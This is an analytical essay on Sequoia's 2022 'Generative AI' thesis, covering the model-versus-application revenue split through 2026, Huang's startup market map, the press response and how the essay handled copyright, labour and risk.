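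Huang and Grady thought model makers would leave building applications to others. Great researchers, they wrote, don't want to learn the details of every job in every industry, so it was "economically rational for them to stop at the API". They noted one exception, ChatGPT. They called applications the most interesting layer for venture capital and expected about 20 application companies to pass $1 billion in revenue. They said the same had happened in the shift to the cloud and again with mobile phones. They described models as the business of the big cloud companies and of financial investors "wowed by science".

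The one exception matters a good deal because it is the biggest product in the field. The argument also has a weakness, which Huang and Grady partly acknowledge near the end of their essay. Most cognitive architectures relied on clever techniques to get more out of a model, and these abilities were becoming "baked deeper into the models themselves". They took this as good news because applications would improve quickly, but it would also leave the wrapper with less to add.

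The model makers also built their own applications. According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $2.5 billion in February 2026 and was the biggest driver of the company's growth. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers brought in more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of its coding tools and a product called ChatGPT Work. Coding may be a special case, because AI researchers write code all day and know the job in detail, so Huang and Grady's argument could still hold for law or medicine.

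### Training a model of one's own

By 2026 Sequoia had changed its description of the market. *Own Your Intelligence*, its guide for founders, says the application layer and the "intelligence layer" are "starting to merge", as model makers move into products and application companies move into training. Sequoia advises some application companies to train an open-weight model further on their own data, whether to cut costs, get faster answers, keep their data private or depend less on a supplier. The guide also cites Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who said that companies buying from a leading lab give up both money and the knowledge they reveal to make the model useful.

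The work starts with an eval, a set of tasks and a way to grade the results. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, built one from more than 1,200 legal tasks, with over 75,000 expert-written grading criteria. The company then trains its model and records each job the model does in real use, including what the user edited, undid or retried. It adds failed tasks to the eval.

This is a partial return to the flywheel of 2022. The edits now come from lawyers as well as marketers, and the company has a test that shows whether training on them helped. Sequoia returns to the flywheel mainly because open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, both Chinese, have come close to the best closed ones. In the past, a startup could spend months on fine-tuning and then lose its gains to the next big release. The small gap today doesn't remove that risk, which depends on how good the next release is. The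 test and the stored data are better protection because the startup can reuse them to train the next open-weight model, though it may have to do so every few months.

Sequoia also argues that owning the model is the best way to protect profit margins when costs rise with use. That is true only for products with very heavy use. Suppose a research team of seven, the size of Harvey's, costs $3.5 million a year, and its model saves half a cent per request. The company needs 700 million requests a year to pay for the team, before any spending on training. Sequoia does say that renting a leading model is still right for many jobs.

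Sequoia has a financial interest in this advice. Fireworks and LangChain, two of the companies that explained the technical steps at the event behind the guide, are in Huang's portfolio. On her Sequoia page, Huang calls Fireworks the leading "own your intelligence" platform. The same page lists Anthropic, a 2026 investment, alongside OpenAI, so Sequoia stands to gain whether startups rent a model or train one. The Anthropic investment is also inconsistent with the 2024 essay, which described models as a business for other kinds of investor.

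### Which layer has earned more

By late 2026, the model companies were far ahead of the startups that built on them. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*) and OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), for a total of about $27 billion.

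Their run rates are higher still, but less reliable. Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion at the end of October. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. By comparison, four times its third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

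Cursor is probably the best case for the application layer. Its maker, Anysphere, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Five times that figure would still be only about a sixteenth of Anthropic's run rate a year later. In August 2026, SpaceX, which also develops AI models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

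The sale supports Sequoia's view of applications as far as returns are concerned. The firm had called them the best layer for venture capital, and Cursor's $60 billion price made its early investors very rich. Cursor's data may have been valuable too, since Kanchwala lists its developer data among SpaceX's gains in *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor In $60 Billion All-Stock Deal*. But a model company bought the most successful startup in the application layer. In a statement quoted in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026), Cursor said the deal would give it the chips "to build stronger models". Anthropic's proposed share price in November valued that company at $916 billion or more, at least fifteen times what SpaceX paid for Cursor.

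Revenue is harder to compare by layer than by company. ChatGPT and Claude Code are applications, so a large part of the model companies' revenue comes from the application layer. When a startup spends its revenue on Claude, the same dollar can count as revenue for both the startup and Anthropic. Huang and Grady may well have been right that applications would earn a lot of money, but model companies have so far collected most of it.

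They have not kept much of it as profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from the end of September, which is more than Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace. The company is growing fast enough that it may be able to pay. Either way, a16z's early judgment that infrastructure companies were the biggest winners still looks right. Amazon and Alphabet both sell computing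 power to Anthropic and own large stakes in it, and Amazon's second-quarter results included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake.

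## The map of startups, the response to the essay and its treatment of risk

When Huang and Grady asked founders to write to them, many of the startups they hoped to fund already existed. On 17 October 2022, four weeks after the essay, Huang posted a one-page market map of these startups on Twitter. People often confuse the map with a chart in the essay.

The schematic chart in *Generative AI* shows kinds of model (text, code, images, speech, video, 3D and a few others) and the kinds of application people might build on each, such as copywriting tools on text models. The October map shows actual companies. The Decoder published its article about the essay and the schematic on 3 October, then added the company map on 19 October, and the page now shows the later chart first.

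### Who was on the map

Huang sorted the companies by what their software produced. Data Phoenix's *Gen AI market map by Sequoia Capital venture investors* gives the map's title as "The Generative AI Application Landscape" and lists some of the entries, including the copywriting tools Copy.ai and Copysmith, the coding tools GitHub and Replit, and the image generators Stability AI, Craiyon and Lexica. Ramirez (2022), in *WellSaid Included in Sequoia Capital Generative AI Market Map*, announced that his company was on the map under "Voice Synthesis" and noted that some categories were still empty.

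Huang's rule was that generative AI had to be core to the product, which would exclude a company that had only added an AI feature to a program people already bought for other reasons. She seems to have applied the rule loosely. GitHub is mainly a place to store and share code, and it belonged to Microsoft, a large, established company. Glean, which Huang named in the same Twitter thread, made search software for companies. Finding an existing document is analytical AI by the essay's definition. Glean became a better fit later, and by 2024 Sequoia Capital was calling it an "AI work assistant".

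Sequoia had led an investment in Glean that May and also owned a stake in OpenAI, which the thread named too, so Huang was mapping a market in which her employer had already invested. This wasn't necessarily self-promotion, since a venture firm is bound to know its own companies best.

Huang posted a second version of the map on 24 October, a week after the first, and thanked the "hundreds of folks who wrote in additions and edits", in a tweet that Data Phoenix reproduces. Sequoia learned from them about companies it had missed, and startups got free advertising from the map. Ramirez told WellSaid's customers that when Sequoia's experts make a list, "the industry pays attention."

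A map like this leaves out revenue, funding and numbers of users, so a reader can't tell a large business from a small one. It also lists each company under one kind of output. This worked badly once products began to handle text, pictures and speech together, so Huang and Grady sorted companies by use case in their 2023 map. They also thought the field was moving from showing off a new technology to solving customers' problems. They put the suppliers of computing power and developer tools on a separate chart.

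### Six companies from the thread

Copywriting was one of the first generative AI businesses to earn substantial revenue. According to a16z, copywriting, image generation and code writing had each passed $100 million in annualised revenue by January 2023. But ChatGPT could already write passable marketing copy for free.

Jasper, the best-known copywriting startup, raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022. It cut staff in July 2023 and replaced its chief executive that September. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI Is Exploding. These Are The Most Important Trends To Know* describes Jasper as running on GPT-4, which anyone with a paid ChatGPT account could also use. Fullcast, which makes sales planning software, bought Copy.ai in 2025.

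Investors valued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, at $1 billion in October 2022. It gave away its best-known product, which made the company famous but brought in little revenue. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and new investors rescued the company that June.

The other three did much better. Investors valued Runway, which makes video tools, at $5.3 billion in February 2026, and Replit at $9 billion soon afterwards. Glean reached $7.2 billion in June 2025, and Huang's Sequoia Capital page still lists it as a holding. Replit's success is slightly weaker evidence for the map's selections, because in October 2022 it was an online code editor that was just adding AI. Most of its growth came after September 2024, when it launched an agent that builds whole programs from a description.

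All three companies that struggled sold either copywriting or images. In 2023 Huang and Grady recalled that these were the two notably overcrowded categories in 2022, when most of the market was still open.

But six companies are too few to judge the map. If they were a random sample and three counted as successes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of successes on the whole map would run from about 12% to 88%. Huang also chose the six as examples, not at random, and she probably picked companies that people had heard of. A proper test would follow every company on the map and similar startups that weren't on it.

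A good grade for the map would also be hard to interpret. Huang listed companies that were using generative AI, and she didn't forecast that they would succeed. She couldn't have included later products, such as Cursor's code editor.

### From newsletters to the New York Times

The Chinese translation was one of the first responses to the essay, but it wasn't independent, because it came from Sequoia's own Chinese publication. The business site Huxiu republished it on 28 September. The translation leaves out the fourth wave, with its forecast of killer apps, and the request for founders to get in touch. Sequoia's translators roughly kept the original title, and the headline about a trillion-dollar business appears only on Huxiu's republication.

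Two days later Workweek covered the essay alongside two other new pieces, *The AI Unbundling* by the technology analyst Ben Thompson and *The Age of Open Models* by the investor Sarah Guo. The newsletter was enthusiastic, though it called the existing tools "still mostly toys" and promised the case against AI in its next issue. On 3 October The Decoder published a summary that repeated the essay's 10% figure and its claim of trillions of dollars in value without testing either.

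The evening Huang posted her map, Stability AI held a party at a San Francisco science museum to celebrate raising $101 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin attended. Kevin Roose covered the party for the New York Times that Friday, nearly six weeks before ChatGPT came out. CUNY Academic Commons' *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I* reproduces his article at length. Roose thought that image generators, unlike NFTs, were used widely enough to justify the excitement. DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users, who made over two million pictures a day. He also described a "feeding frenzy among investors" and quoted Sequoia's line about trillions of dollars.

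Newcomer described the same rush on the same day, in an article that began "Goodbye Web3. Hello, generative AI." In a single week, Sequoia had published its map, the investment firm Coatue had published a white paper, and The Information had reported on investors' fear of missing out. The investor Elad Gil had also argued that startups would take a larger share of the value than in earlier waves of AI.

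The Times returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release. *A New Area of A.I. Booms, Even Amid the Tech Gloom* (Griffith and Metz, 2023) reported that investors had put at least $1.37 billion into generative AI companies in 2022 across 78 deals, almost as much as in the previous five years combined. The average deal was about $18 million. Jasper and Stability AI alone had raised $226 million, equal to about a sixth of the total. Eugenia Kuyda, who ran the chatbot company Replika, said more than 30 venture firms had contacted her. She turned them down because Replika was already profitable.

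Griffith and Metz also quoted the "trillions" line, crediting it to "investors at Sequoia Capital". Their article, the most widely read newspaper account, opened with talks that would value OpenAI at about $29 billion, but didn't mention that Sequoia owned part of OpenAI and so had an interest in the outcome. It also left out the 10% figure behind the forecast.

The essay probably helped only a little to start the rush. Jordan Jacobs, whose Toronto firm Radical Ventures had invested in AI for years, told Griffith and Metz in January that people had thought his firm were geniuses "for the past six months". By his account, the mood changed in the summer, before the essay appeared. Michael Dempsey, an investor at Compound, attributed the rush to investors needing something new to be excited about after a crypto crash and a bad year for technology shares. The essay gave such investors a respectable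 source to quote.

### The spread of the term

Huang and Grady did not coin "generative AI". Dictionary.com's entry for *Generative AI* dates the first recorded use to 1990–95. In *Defining Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Ronge, Maier and Rathgeber say the term emerged only in the mid-2010s. Perhaps the dictionary's editors counted any appearance of the two words together, while the philosophers looked for the term in its current sense. They also point out that the main technical papers on image generators don't use the term. Those papers describe "generative models", a much older idea from statistics.

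Businesses had also heard the term. Gartner (2021), which advises companies on technology, listed generative AI among its emerging technologies that August, alongside NFTs and quantum machine learning. Two months later, at a Gartner conference, the analyst David Groombridge presented it as one of the top trends for 2022, but neither list made the term widely known.

According to Ronge and colleagues, Google searches for "generative AI" only really began in the second half of 2022. The possible causes all fall within those six months, so the timing alone doesn't show which was responsible. Stable Diffusion came out on 22 August, the essay on 19 September, the map on 17 October and ChatGPT on 30 November.

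The essay probably helped to settle the name "generative AI" among investors. Other terms were in use in September. Thompson and Guo wrote about much the same subject with other words in their titles, and the venture firm NFX was promoting "generative tech". By 21 October Roose was calling generative AI "the wonky umbrella term" for AI that doesn't just analyse existing data but creates something new, which is very close to the essay's distinction. NFX eventually adopted the term, and the current version of its essay uses "Generative AI" throughout.

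ChatGPT probably did more than the essay to spread the term among everybody else. In January 2023 Griffith and Metz still put it in quotation marks and explained it. AI Business' *There's No Such Thing as 'Generative AI'* (2023), an essay by a Cambridge researcher who objected to the term, dated its dramatic rise to "the tail-end of last year", which fits ChatGPT better than an essay from September. Huang and Grady claimed only that the market "even kept" the name, which seems fair.

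### The doubts

Griffith and Metz reported four doubts about the boom. The hype might have run ahead of reality, AI companies might need permission for the data they train on, large companies such as Google might crush the startups, and many startups had little to protect them from competitors. Dempsey added that many teams pitching themselves as AI companies had no AI skills.

Huang and Grady had already conceded much of this. In *Generative AI* they called the early applications "somewhat gimmicky and thin, with unclear competitive differentiation and business models", and they named copyright as an open question. But they compared the gimmicky products to the first iPhone apps, and readers knew that better apps had followed, so the admission was also reassuring.

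Huang and Grady had much less to say about Google, and a year later they admitted that established companies had moved faster than they expected. The Times' unnamed sceptics judged this better than Sequoia did.

### Two sentences on risk

The essay's "Hurdles and Risks" section is two sentences long, about thirty words in total. Huang and Grady write that there are "plenty of kinks around business models and technology to iron out" and that questions over "copyright, trust & safety and costs are far from resolved".

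Copyright, trust and safety, and costs are all problems that a startup might have to solve before it could make money. A startup could be sued over copyright. "Trust and safety" is the industry's broad term for keeping fraud, abuse and other harmful material off a service. Griffith and Metz were more specific, writing that Google and Meta had held back their own systems because the systems often produced misinformation, hate speech and biased images of women and people of color. Costs harm only the company that pays them.

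The partners were more careful about copyright than some of their rivals, such as NFX, which told founders that the output of these models was "not plagiarized". Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in November 2022, and artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney two months later. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

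Yet elsewhere in *Generative AI*, Huang and Grady present what artists complain about as an attraction. They write that all of art history and pop culture "is now encoded in these large models", so anyone can use styles that once took "a lifetime to master". Illustrators who had spent that long mastering a style might have wanted to know who would be paid when others used it.

Huang and Grady write that generative AI may completely replace "certain functions", but they say so in the paragraph about better, faster and cheaper creation and don't return to it when they discuss risks. They don't mention what happens to the people who performed those functions. This is a serious gap, because their argument depends on the labour of "billions of workers" and some of the promised savings would come from employing fewer of them.

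The essay also doesn't discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. This omission is easier to defend, because GPT-3 wrote text on request and then stopped, and a guide to copywriting startups doesn't obviously need a section on catastrophe. But the partners allowed themselves to "dream multiple decades out" when they described the benefits. They could have looked as far ahead for the dangers, especially since Sequoia had invested in OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

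### What Huang and Grady said later

A month after the essay, Ramirez quoted Huang speaking more frankly about the law. "There isn’t a legal framework for this stuff," she said, and she thought progress would be very hard until there was one. She was right that the law was unclear, but investors and AI companies went ahead anyway.

In September 2023 Huang and Grady listed "Copyright and ethics and existential dread" among the things they had got right. They deserve some credit for copyright. The claim about existential dread is odd, because the original essay contains none, and they don't discuss it under that heading in 2023 either. They write about musicians and illustrators, some of them "rightfully outraged", and about startups that don't want to become the next Napster, the music-sharing service that copyright lawsuits shut down. They also complain that the rules are opaque and that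 Europe's proposed regulation is "heavy-handed".

Earlier in the same piece, Huang and Grady mention that debates over "looming superintelligence" had consumed Washington. They then write that, "perhaps most worryingly", there was a rumour in Silicon Valley that generative AI wasn't useful. Venture capitalists have real reason to worry about that, but it is still striking to see it ranked above the debates over superintelligence.

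In October 2024, while discussing competition, Huang and Grady addressed a related prediction that one model company would become powerful enough to absorb every application. They accepted that this could happen if a company achieved "takeoff", meaning that its AI kept improving itself and pulled away from all the others, but wrote that "we have seen no evidence of this". They cited falling prices and fierce competition between models as evidence against it. These show that no company had pulled away by 2024, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one could, because competitors can stay close until one finds a faster way to improve its models.

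By 2026 Huang had changed her wording and perhaps her view. "We're entering a takeoff moment", she writes in her Sequoia Capital profile, in which systems that learn continuously "will outstrip those that don't". She may mean something milder than she and Grady did in 2024, since a system can learn continuously from its users without redesigning itself. She doesn't explain the change. She concludes that she should look for founders who know how to "wield that power".

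The profile also mentions alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, which was missing in 2022. Huang lists it among the newer subjects she loves discussing with friends, and she praises the young founders of Standard Intelligence, one of her investments, for caring deeply about it. She doesn't say what she thinks could go wrong if alignment fails, or whether she would turn down a company that neglected it.

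Huang is blunter about public opinion, writing that "AI is a hated technology outside Silicon Valley." She admires founders who work to win over customers in hospitals, schools and public safety. She doesn't say why people hate AI, but *Generative AI* may suggest one reason. It invited readers to "imagine the potential to automate agency work" in advertising without mentioning the people who worked at the agencies.
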